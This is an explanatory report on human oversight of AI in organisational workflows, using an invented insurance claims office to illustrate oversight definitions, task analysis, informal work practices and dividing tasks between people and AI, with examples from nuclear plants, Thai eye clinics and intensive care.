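# Human oversight of AI in organisational workflows: analysing tasks, redefining roles and managing the change

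## What human oversight means when AI joins a workflow

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work an organisation assigns to people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce its risks. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, banks to flag suspicious payments, and public authorities to draft decisions on benefits. The system usually takes over some of the tasks in a workflow. People keep the rest and take on new ones, such as checking and correcting the system's output and deciding whether the organisation should use the system at all.

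Human oversight of machines predates AI. Engineers and psychologists spent decades studying how people supervise automatic controls in aircraft, power stations and factories, and much of the vocabulary of oversight comes from their work. The same questions now arise in offices and clinics that use AI. They also apply to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal someone has given them. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

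### A claims office as an example

This section illustrates its terms with an insurance claims office; the office and its figures are invented. The office receives 1,000 claims a day. Each claim takes 12 minutes to decide, which adds up to 200 hours of work, so each of the 25 handlers decides 40 claims in a full eight-hour day. Without AI, the handlers get 3% of the decisions wrong, or 30 a day. The office then brings in an AI system that proposes a decision on each claim, and 4% of its proposals are wrong, or 40 a day.

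If the handlers accepted every proposal, the office would make ten more mistakes a day than before. To get back to the old figure, they would have to correct ten of the 40 wrong proposals without introducing errors into any of the 960 right ones. They would also have to be quick, because a handler who reworks the whole claim needs the old 12 minutes and the office saves no time. The system's value therefore depends heavily on how accurately and quickly people check its proposals.

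### Two layers of work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Software may support them, and several people, departments or organisations may share the work. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

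The definition covers only deliberate oversight. A claims handler who happens to notice an odd payment on a colleague's screen has helped, but nobody gave the handler the job, training or time to check payments, and the office can't rely on it happening again. Monitoring without any power to intervene also falls outside the definition. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

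The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions rather than being a procedural formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

Gaube and colleagues set out three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last:

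- **Handover:** a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the claims office, a handler would take back a claim that the system could not process.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. The handler would have to spot some of the 40 wrong proposals among the 1,000.
- **Synergy:** people override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and machine together outperform either alone. For the office that would mean fewer than 30 wrong decisions a day.

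Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer covers the organisation's work with the AI system, including the task and its risks, the system, the people who use it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer covers monitoring the task layer and intervening in it, and has its own staff, tools and procedures. In the task layer of their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and radiologists interpret the images and make the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

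An operator does the work with the AI system, and an overseer is someone the organisation has assigned to monitor the system and intervene. One person can hold both roles. A radiologist who uses the tool on a patient's scan, sees that its output is wrong and overrides it has acted in both roles within a few minutes. The claims handlers would also hold both. This overlap makes it easy for an organisation to add oversight to a job without allowing any time for it.

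Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further by what the overseer examines. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. For example, a handler corrects a proposal before the office pays. In systemic oversight, someone studies results over days or weeks and might notice that the system undervalues water damage and have it retrained. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A handler often has to pass a problem from one level to another, because correcting individual claims doesn't repair a fault in the model.

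The paper proposes the framework but does not show that organisations which adopt it suffer less harm. It applies the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by completing a written template for each. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is modest evidence that writing these down is useful, and the distinction between the layers is useful even without this evidence.

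### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three older labels describe how closely people are involved. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the oldest, human-in-the-loop, to the engineering of missile fire-control systems in the 1950s. The loop was a control loop, in which a device measures the state of something, adjusts it and measures again. The human was a component of the loop, but was hard to model mathematically because people change their behaviour to suit the task. Birmingham and Taylor, two researchers of the period, wanted the operator to have to do no more than "a simple amplifier" would. They also recognised that people might monitor the machine for safety, but treated this as a separate matter.

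Anderson and Fort found that by the 1990s writers had come to use the phrase for simulations with live participants, people training machine-learning algorithms, and almost any human involvement with a computer. "Human-on-the-loop" appeared in print in 2000, in work on devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. By 2011 it described someone monitoring the planning of drone missions.

The definitions that most policy documents now repeat come from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* to the European Commission in April 2019. The group repeated them the following year in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire for organisations:

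- **Human-in-the-loop** is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop** is the capability for human intervention during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation.
- **Human-in-command** is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That can include a decision not to use it.

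The definition of human-in-the-loop requires only the capability to intervene, so a reviewer who could change every decision but never looks at one would still satisfy it. Taken literally, the definition of human-on-the-loop has a person intervene in the design and only monitor afterwards, whereas *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a supervisor who steps in whenever necessary.

Anderson and Fort credit the expert group with coining or borrowing human-in-command in 2019, though they found online uses from 2017. An early user was the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, which adopted its opinion *Artificial Intelligence* in May 2017. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, said in the EESC's press release that people should command "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks they transfer to it. The Global Commission on the Future of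 Work also used the phrase in *Work for a brighter future*, which the International Labour Organization released in January 2019. The commission meant that human beings take the final decisions affecting work, which could cover every decision about a worker or only the large ones about how to organise the job.

Later writers have resolved that ambiguity in opposite directions. According to an account on Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used human-in-command at a London conference in September 2026 to mean the closest form of control, with in-the-loop as his middle option. Under human-in-command, an agent may prepare a contract negotiation but takes no binding action without a person's sign-off. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023) likewise equates the term with active human involvement in every decision and a very high workload, and gives the use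 of a calculator as an example. Elsewhere, the same white paper describes human-in-command as supervision of the system's operation and deployment. Jose Luis Marín, a consultant writing for the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es (2026), uses the term for people who set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, audit the results and can suspend the system, which may itself run with considerable autonomy.

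The disagreement matters to anyone who writes the term into a policy or contract. At the claims office, Shah's definition would have a person review 1,000 decisions a day, whereas Marín's could mean that nobody reviews any of them.

The meaning of "human-in-the-loop" has loosened too. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, places the human contribution at "strategic points". *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, paraphrases the expert group's definition as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle. People could meet that description by designing, testing and periodically reviewing a claims system without ever seeing a claim.

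Anderson and Fort argue that labels made for control engineering cannot serve an ethical purpose, and they propose replacing them with a scale of human participation in the communities that produce technology. The old labels are still useful for organising office work, provided that each has one meaning. The rest of this report uses the definitions below, which are close to the expert group's.

| Term | Meaning | At the claims office |
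|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person can intervene in every decision cycle; in workflows, the person usually approves each output before it takes effect | A handler accepts or changes each proposal before the office pays or refuses |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts without case-by-case approval while a person monitors it and can intervene | The system settles simple claims; an overseer watches the results and can stop it |
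| Human-in-command | People oversee the system's whole activity and decide when, how and whether the organisation uses it | Managers choose which kinds of claim the system may handle, and can withdraw it |

All three can operate together in one workflow because they apply to different things: a single output, a running process, and the organisation's use of the system as a whole. The office could let the system settle broken-windscreen claims under monitoring, require a handler's approval for injury claims, and have managers decide where the boundary between the two lies. AI HLEG allowed for such mixtures in its questionnaire, where it asks which forms of oversight a system has and invites the organisation to "choose as many as appropriate".

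### What automation leaves to people

All these arrangements rely on someone who can notice when the system is wrong and act on it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial process plants and flight decks to explain why automation tends to undermine that ability. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of their work as possible, leaving them "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that could not be automated. Broadly, operators must monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

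Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades with disuse. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that this kind of knowledge develops only through practice and feedback. An experienced operator who has spent a long period watching a machine may therefore have become an inexperienced one. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no such preparation. Because the take-over comes when something has already gone wrong, the operator also needs more skill than usual and a lighter load.

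Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways worse, although it looks easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but somebody must then notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log is of limited help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also noted that a long run of acceptable performance makes operators even less watchful. This is an early description of what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, without enough checking.

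Bainbridge's more basic objection was that the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, then asks a person to confirm that it is making them properly. The person cannot follow the computer's reasoning at the computer's speed, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the organisation had already found human judgment inadequate for those decisions, Bainbridge saw no basis for preferring it now.

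The half-hour limit does not apply directly to the claims office, because a handler who reads 40 proposals a day is busier than someone watching a quiet dial. The task is also not impossible in Bainbridge's sense, since the handlers' own decisions are wrong less often than the system's proposals (3% against 4%). But their judgment is useful only if they exercise it, and that takes time. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

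Bainbridge's argument about practice fits the office much better. Each handler would see fewer than two wrong proposals a day on average, and fewer still if the system improved. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point more than forty years later, arguing that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

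Bainbridge also saw that the damage could take years to appear. The automated plants of her day relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The 25 claims handlers would likewise start with years of experience deciding claims unaided, but a handler who joined after the AI system arrived might never have decided a claim alone.

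## Recording how the work is done before AI arrives

Before it changes anything, the claims office needs to record how its handlers decide claims, because it can't observe them working unaided once the AI system is in use. Without that record, it can't tell which tasks the system has taken over or whether the new arrangement is better than the old.

Task analysis is the systematic description of the steps, information, decisions and skills that a piece of work requires. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Roth, O'Hara and colleagues, 2020), a research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces it to Frederick W. Taylor's time and motion studies of shop-floor workers in the early 1900s. Taylor could see most of what he wanted to record, but much of a claims handler's work can't be seen, so an office needs one method for recording the steps and another for the judgements.

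### Breaking a claim into steps

Hierarchical task analysis starts from what the work is meant to achieve and divides it into smaller and smaller parts:

1. The analyst states the goal as a result, such as "decide a water-damage claim correctly".
2. The analyst divides the goal into subgoals, which together must be enough to achieve it.
3. The analyst divides each subgoal into operations. In an operation, a person receives some information, acts on it and gets feedback on whether the action worked.
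4. At each level the analyst writes a plan, which gives the order of the parts and the conditions for doing them. People may do some parts in any order, some in strict sequence and others only if something happens.
5. A stopping rule tells the analyst how far to go. A common rule multiplies the probability of a mistake by its cost, and ends the division once the result is small enough to accept.

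The table below applies this to a water-damage claim at the invented office. The times, also invented, are averages that add up to the 12 minutes a handler spends on a claim.

| Subgoal | Operations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish what the customer is claiming | 1.1 Read the form; 1.2 look through the photographs and repair estimate | 2 |
| 2. Check the cover | 2.1 Confirm that the policy was in force; 2.2 identify the cause of the damage; 2.3 compare the cause with the exclusions | 3 |
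| 3. Test the customer's account | 3.1 Compare the account with the photographs; 3.2 look up earlier claims; 3.3 phone the customer | 4 |
| 4. Set the amount | 4.1 Compare the estimate with the price list; 4.2 deduct the part of the loss that the customer bears | 2 |
| 5. Issue the decision | 5.1 Record the reasons; 5.2 send the letter | 1 |

In the main plan, the handler does 1 and then 2. If the policy excludes the cause, the handler goes straight to 5 and refuses the claim. Otherwise, they do 3, 4 and 5. If a document is missing at any point, the handler asks for it and sets the claim aside. Subgoal 3 has its own plan, in which the handler does 3.1 and 3.2 in either order, and 3.3 only if doubt remains.

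The plans are easy to leave out, but they contain much of what an AI system could get wrong. Someone who read only the list of operations would think that handlers phone every customer.

Under the stopping rule, the analyst can stop at operation 4.2, because handlers seldom make a mistake there and a mistake costs a small, known sum. Operation 2.2 needs further analysis. If the policy covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak, a handler who confuses the two gets the whole claim wrong. The analyst could divide 2.2 into "look at the stain" and "decide how old it is", but this wouldn't explain how an experienced handler can tell the stain's age.

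### Finding out how experts judge

Cognitive task analysis describes what makes a task mentally difficult and what knowledge and strategies people need to do it well. Roth and colleagues present it as a supplement to step-by-step methods, which they say concentrate on visible activity and tend to show the task as designers, procedure writers and trainers think people should do it. They add that step-by-step methods reveal little about what makes a situation hard and suit planned work better than unforeseen events.

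In a case from nuclear power, for example, operators manually controlled the water fed to the steam generators while starting up a plant. The water level often passed a limit, which shut the plant down automatically and caused costly delays. The shutdowns could not be explained from the written procedure, which was a clear sequence of easy steps.

In 1988 Roth and Woods reported what they had learned from observing and interviewing experienced operators. The water level responded counter-intuitively to changes in reactor power and feedwater, and the instruments measured flow inaccurately at low power. The feedwater operator also had to know what the reactor and turbine operators were about to do. The operators had developed their own ways of anticipating these effects. The findings informed training and new displays, and contributed to moves towards automatic control.

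Analysts can draw out this kind of knowledge in several ways. In the critical decision method, they interview people about real, difficult incidents. They can also watch people at work, or ask them to think aloud while solving a real or simulated problem. Roth and colleagues recommend combining methods where possible.

At the claims office, an analyst might ask a handler about a claim that looked routine but wasn't, including what the handler noticed first and what a new colleague would have missed. The handler might answer that brown rings on the plaster pointed to months of slow leaking, although the customer had reported a burst pipe the day before. The analyst would then record the decision, why it is hard, the cue and the mistake a beginner would make. If the handler settled the matter by phoning a neighbour, the analyst would record that too, since an AI system that receives only the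 form and photographs would lack the neighbour's account.

Experts can be mistaken about their own work. Roth and colleagues warn that operators may misunderstand the system they control or use poor strategies, and they suggest comparing interviews with an independent description of how the system works. The office could check a sample of closed claims to see whether brown rings did indicate slow leaks. This check matters more for a cue such as a customer's address, because relying on it might reflect prejudice.

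### When each method is worth its cost

Hierarchical analysis is worth doing for any workflow that AI is about to enter, at least to the level of detail in the table above. It needs little more than the written procedure, some hours of observation and a few conversations. Cognitive analysis is more demanding because it takes up experts' time. Eight two-hour interviews would use 16 hours of handlers' time, enough to decide 80 claims, in addition to the analyst's own work. That is little compared with 1,000 decisions a day, but it would be excessive for an operation such as deducting a fixed sum.

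The expense makes most sense where a wrong judgement has serious consequences, where experienced people do much better than beginners, or where people keep failing at a task that looks easy on paper. Similarly, the tasks the NRC recommends analysing include those that are new or greatly changed, those that place high demands on people, and the monitoring of automation. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human and organisational factors aspects of implementing new technologies* (2017) says that effort should be proportionate to how new the change is and how critical the tasks are.

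The two methods produce different information. Roth and colleagues describe how Salmon and colleagues (2010) used both hierarchical analysis and cognitive work analysis, a form of cognitive task analysis, to design a military planning tool. The outputs did not overlap, as cognitive work analysis identified the functions the tool had to support and hierarchical analysis supplied the detailed steps.

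Some evidence also suggests that the cognitive methods improve results. People performed better with control displays designed from cognitive work analysis than with conventional ones, especially when they had to diagnose something abnormal. But the methods have mostly been used to design displays. In a 2012 review that Roth and colleagues summarise, 53 applications were to interface design and only six to function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines. An organisation that uses these methods to decide what to hand over to AI is therefore relying partly on their success in display design.

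### Work as done

Both methods can still produce a false record if people describe the official version of their job. Human factors specialists distinguish this version from "work as done", which is how people actually do the job.

In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a project with Mark Sujan on how AI and automation might fit into intensive care units. They used several methods, including SHERPA, a technique for predicting human errors. When they mapped the work, they learned that nurses sometimes gave drugs that no doctor had prescribed. Hospital rules forbade this, but nurses did it when a patient needed a drug urgently and no doctor was available. They saw less risk if the nurse was experienced, the drug was less potent or the patient was already receiving it.

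Furniss thought a new system could allow for the practice. The nurse would record the drug, and the system would alert a doctor to review and authorise it at once. The nurses told the researchers that this could not go into the system and were uneasy about telling management, who they thought would "double down and exclude it". Yet a system built on the official rule might have blocked the drug, forcing nurses to delay treatment or find a workaround, possibly a more dangerous one.

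This is one consultant's recollection, from an undated blog post he drafted with an AI assistant, and it gives no figure for how often the nurses did this. Other research has found similar gaps. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observers in several hospitals judged 76 infusions (3.8%) to be unauthorised. Most were fluids, such as those used to flush a line, but they also included insulin. In another case, staff decided to sedate a patient again and restarted a drug without a new prescription.

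Colleagues may know about such practices and even depend on them. In *Nurses' Self‐Reported Practices and Prescribers' Expectations in Intravenous Fluid Therapy*, 192 of 279 nurses surveyed said they started intravenous fluids on their own initiative, and 20 of the 25 prescribers expected nurses to start, stop or change fluids independently.

Computer logs can give a false picture of how work is done, so they can't always replace awkward conversations with staff. *I know I shouldn't but …* describes nurses who were supposed to take an electronic medication record to the bedside and use it as they gave each drug. Some left the workstation in the corridor and memorised the medications, while others worked from a printout and signed the drugs off before or after giving them. The log would have shown an orderly sequence with the wrong times.

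Honest analysis therefore puts workers at risk, because managers may punish the people who revealed a forbidden practice. But if the analyst leaves the practice out, the organisation may build a system that prevents people from doing something necessary. Workers who have seen a colleague disciplined will describe the procedure in the manual next time, and the organisation won't learn how they actually work.

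Analysts can reduce the risk but not remove it. Before the first interview, they should get management to agree in writing who will see the notes and that nobody will use them for discipline. They should tell workers about any exception, such as a duty to report serious danger, because a promise of complete secrecy may be impossible to keep. Analysts can also describe a practice in their notes without naming the person or shift. This gives only weak protection in an office of 25 handlers, so it helps to hear about the same practice from several people before reporting it.

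The report should also describe a workaround in terms of the need it meets, such as "patients sometimes need a drug urgently when no doctor is available". This shows a designer what the system must handle, whereas a manager who reads "nurses break the prescribing rule" may look for someone to blame. The people who described the work should check the wording before managers see it. If they still don't want the workaround reported, the analyst can leave it out and report only that urgent cases need a faster route to a doctor. The record is then less complete, but it still shows the need without exposing anyone.

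### What researchers saw in the Thai clinics

Google's work on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is an early example of studying a medical AI system where it is used. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a deep learning system to detect the disease. At the time, such systems were expected to improve workflows and outcomes, but this had not been fully demonstrated in clinics. The study found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

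The observations also revealed differences between nurses that a job description would not show. In the clinics' own workflow, a nurse assessed every photograph of the eye and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, though most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. A record that stated only "the nurse assesses the photograph" would have omitted this variation, and anyone who then compared the AI system with "the nurse" would have got a different answer depending on which nurse they chose.

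In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the lead researcher explained that such studies aim to learn how care is delivered, and so how an algorithm might help or inadvertently hinder it. Later researchers have done this kind of work earlier, at the planning stage. For *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* (2023), specialists in ophthalmology, family medicine and design at US universities used a human-centred approach to plan a screening programme. Discovering a problem at this stage costs less than discovering it after the equipment has reached the clinic.

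### Two written procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Singapore's data protection authority have published procedures that include a record of existing work, but they ask for very different amounts of evidence. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, is the nuclear procedure. NRC staff use its twelve elements to review how companies applying for permits and licences have dealt with human factors.

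The NRC expects applicants to study existing work early, through a review of operating experience. They should interview staff from comparable plants about normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, and about alarms, procedures and training. Applicants then divide functions between people and machines, and analyse the tasks given to people. For each task, they should establish what information, decisions, communication, time, staff and abilities it requires. They repeat the analysis as the design develops.

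The instructions for modifying an existing plant are the most useful for an office. The NRC tells applicants to look for notes and memory aids that operators have added to their equipment, because these suggest the old design did not fully meet their needs. A claims analyst could look for sticky notes and private spreadsheets for the same reason.

*A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), sets out a six-step procedure that suits any sector: break jobs into tasks, assess how AI could affect each task, decide whether to use it, consult managers and employees, choose a timetable, and combine the changed tasks into a new job. A task consists of an action, an object and a purpose. An information security analyst's job, for instance, breaks down into 11 tasks, including "monitor virus reports".

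| | NRC | PDPC |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Reviewing safety in nuclear plants | Redesigning jobs in any organisation |
| Evidence of existing work | Operating experience, including staff interviews | Job descriptions or procedures, or interviews or observation |
| Detail | Information, decisions, timing, workload and teamwork for each task | A list of tasks, with suggested survey ratings of importance, effort and frequency |
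| Workers' preferences | Not a main concern | Workers say which tasks they value and would like to automate |
| Main weakness for an office | Heavy, and its methods capture judgement poorly | An organisation can start from documents alone |

The Singapore guide's first step lets an organisation take the tasks from a job description, and the guide's own evidence makes clear that this is a weakness. Researchers at the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, whose work underlies the guide, watched professionals through their daily routines. They found that managers and colleagues in other departments commonly had an incomplete and oversimplified picture of the work. Job descriptions often contain the same simplified picture, and PDPC itself warns that introducing AI on the basis of such a picture could be counter-productive.

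The claims office could follow Singapore's sequence and use the NRC's questions for the tasks that matter most. It could still start from documents if it then corrected them. In *Development of Human and Technology Integration Guidance for Work Optimization*, Kovesdi, Spangler and colleagues (2024) propose a ten-step method for nuclear plants that includes mapping the current process, learning from the people who do the work, and then redrawing the map. They had not yet demonstrated the method with an industry partner, and the benefits they reported came from modelling.

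### What the finished record must contain

A record that can support later decisions contains:

- the goal, subgoals, operations and plans, including what people do when a document is missing or a computer fails
- the information each operation uses and where it comes from, including phone calls, private notes and colleagues
- the important judgements, with the cues experts use, the mistakes beginners make and any check on whether the cues are reliable
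- the volume of work, the time it takes and the current error rate, with the method of measurement, so that the office can later compare its 12 minutes and 3% with the new figures
- differences between people, shifts and sites
- informal practices and the reasons for them, under the agreed rules on who may see them
- the tasks that workers value or learn from
- whom the analysts observed or interviewed, when they did so, and which workers checked the result.

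Several signs suggest that the record describes the manual instead of the work:

- The steps use the same words as the written procedure.
- Nobody in the record skips a step, changes the order or asks a colleague for help.
- The analysts spoke only to managers and trainers, or watched only on a quiet day.
- Every case takes about the same time, and that time matches the official target.
- There are no sticky notes, private spreadsheets or workarounds.
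- Workers approve the record without correcting anything, or laugh when they read it.
- A competent newcomer who followed it exactly would soon get stuck.

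## Dividing the tasks between people and AI

Function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines, is a choice to make task by task. Deciding a water-damage claim includes work as different as reading a form, judging the age of a stain and phoning a customer, so whether AI can handle claims as a whole is too broad a question. The claims office has now recorded these operations and can ask whether AI can handle each one. It must also check afterwards how the choices fit together, because a sensible choice for each task can still leave the handlers with a bad job.

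### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. It listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer can use such a list to give each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it better.

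The comparison is a reasonable start, but it goes out of date as machines improve. Computers now recognise many of the patterns that the 1951 list left to people. Averages can also mislead. The office's handlers make fewer mistakes overall than the system does, but the system might still do better on one kind of claim, so handlers should not necessarily decide everything.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), an article about robots that work with people, objects to relying on task allocation at all, because whether a person or a machine suits a task can change with time and circumstances. Some systems therefore reassign tasks during the work, but the designer then has to work out what to change, when to change it, and how each change will affect everything else. The article adds that assigning tasks doesn't settle how to coordinate them, and that people and machines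 often have to do the most important tasks together.

### Automating whatever can be automated

Another approach is to automate every task the technology can do and give people the rest. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* that building full automation may be the first instinct of many developers. This approach promises the largest immediate saving in labour.

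Nobody designs the job that remains for people, which was Bainbridge's complaint about process plants. Handlers at the claims office might be left with missing documents, phone calls and complaints, all about claims they had not judged themselves, and they would get little practice at judging claims.

In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) says that organisations must avoid leaving people only marginal tasks. Good work, on this view, includes preparation, planning, execution and control, uses a range of skills, and lets people learn and see the effect of what they do. This principle comes from research on work design, not from a trial of AI. A quick way to apply it is to write out the tasks left to people as a job description and ask whether someone doing that job could stay good at it.

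### Designing how people and AI depend on each other

Johnson and colleagues start from what each party needs from the other. In their terms, a person or machine is dependent if it lacks the knowledge, skills, abilities or resources to do an activity competently alone. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties use to manage these dependencies in shared work. A need is "hard" if the work can't go ahead without help, and "soft" if help would improve the work.

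When a form is ambiguous, the claims system has a hard dependency on the handler, because only the handler can phone the customer. A handler judging a stain has only a soft dependency on the system. They could do it unaided, but might do it better if the system brought up an earlier claim for the same ceiling. A list of who does what would leave out these dependencies.

For these relationships to work, the machine must be observable, predictable and directable. At the office, this could mean that handlers see which documents the system used, know what it does when one is missing, and can have it reassess the claim by giving it a new fact.

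A drawback of such arrangements is that each relationship can create new needs. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog, which helps a blind person find the way but needs that person to direct it. Similarly, a handler who learns something on the phone must enter it before the system can use it, and enough of these exchanges would use up the time the system saves. The method also comes from robotics, and its designers illustrate it with their results in a robotics competition, so its value in an office is less certain. It is probably most useful after a comparison has suggested who might do each task, when the office has to design what passes between people and the system.

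### Four functions within a claim

Designers can also divide a single task. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a model with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The table applies the model to a water-damage claim.

| Function | In the claim | With a little automation | With a lot of automation |
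|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Read the form, look at the photographs, find earlier claims | The system finds earlier claims when a handler asks | The system collects every document and requests missing ones |
| Analysing it | Identify the cause, compare it with the exclusions, test the customer's account | The system highlights the exclusions about water | The system names the likely cause and points out contradictions |
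| Selecting a decision | Pay, refuse or investigate, and set the amount | The system lists the options | The system decides |
| Carrying it out | Record the reasons, send the letter, pay | The system drafts the letter | The system sends the letter and pays |

The office's system proposes a decision that a handler can change, so selecting a decision is partly automated. The office could still automate document collection completely and leave the letter to the handler.

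Irons and colleagues reviewed research on these functions and report that automating the decision brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three, and that people accept it less readily. Automating the decision also tends to reduce people's awareness of the situation, whereas automating information collection can improve it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended no more than moderate automation of deciding and acting, because a person who must take over from a failed machine may not know what is going on.

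This is a good reason to begin with document collection, but the functions affect each other. If the system finds only three of a customer's four earlier claims, it influences the handler's decision. A scale of automation doesn't show such connections, which is why Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that levels of autonomy are an incomplete basis for designing teams of people and machines.

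### Dividing the work of intensive care

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) analysed intensive care work task by task. Bienefeld observed clinicians for 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours each. The researchers used these observations and hospital documents to identify six core tasks across six units, and two department heads checked the analysis.

They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The panel consisted of 19 data scientists from universities and health technology manufacturers. For each task, they chose the best of four divisions of work from a technical point of view:

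- AI can't significantly improve on what people do.
- AI helps people, who are always needed.
- AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable.
- AI works alone, and people deal with faults.

The panel also said whether AI should be used for each task at all, considering social and ethical concerns. After three rounds, the panel had reached consensus on how to divide every task, which the researchers defined as more than 70% agreement. The researchers also interviewed 61 clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) for 60 to 90 minutes each.

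| Task | Division chosen by the panel | Agreement on the division | Panel members in favour of using AI | What clinicians wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | AI works alone | 72.7% | 92% | Automation, if they no longer had to watch the system |
| Documenting clinical information | AI could work alone, but people improve reliability | 90.1% | 100% | A high degree of automation, with people checking for errors |
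| Analysing medical data | AI could work alone, but people improve reliability | 100% | 92% | Advice that they could accept or reject |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | AI helps people | 90.1% | 92% | Information such as drug interactions, but no treatment started by the system |
| Making a diagnosis | AI helps people | 90.1% | 53% | Help, with the final decision left to them |
| Interacting with patients | AI can't significantly help | 90.1% | 0% | No AI |

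Nearly all the panel's members thought AI could help with diagnosis, but 47% thought that hospitals should not use it for this. Opponents were concerned about bias, transparency and fairness, and some thought AI would take away the part of the work that makes someone a doctor. The clinicians all favoured using AI for diagnosis if they kept the final decision. None of them mentioned a threat to their own status, but they worried that a system would treat every patient the same way. The data scientists had therefore misjudged what mattered to clinicians, which is a good reason to ask the people who do the work. The clinicians did not raise bias, but that does not make the panel's concern about it less valid.

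Monitoring was the only task that the panel gave to AI alone. One data scientist argued that the amount of data already overwhelms even experienced clinicians. A nurse said that existing AI systems still needed watching, which doubled the effort and left less time for patients. Full automation would solve this only if the system were very reliable.

Bienefeld and colleagues turned their results into a decision chart. They recommend leaving a task to AI alone if the system is almost perfectly reliable and there are no ethical or social concerns. If the system is less reliable, people and AI can share the task, provided that people can interpret its output or that someone else is accountable for the result. If neither condition holds, they recommend leaving the task to people.

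The study recorded experts' opinions about what would work and did not test any of these divisions on patients. Seeing the group's answers may also have led some experts to conform. In the feasibility percentages, the paper counts one expert as 9.1% of the panel and two as 18.2%, as if there were 11 respondents rather than 19, although it reports that nobody dropped out.

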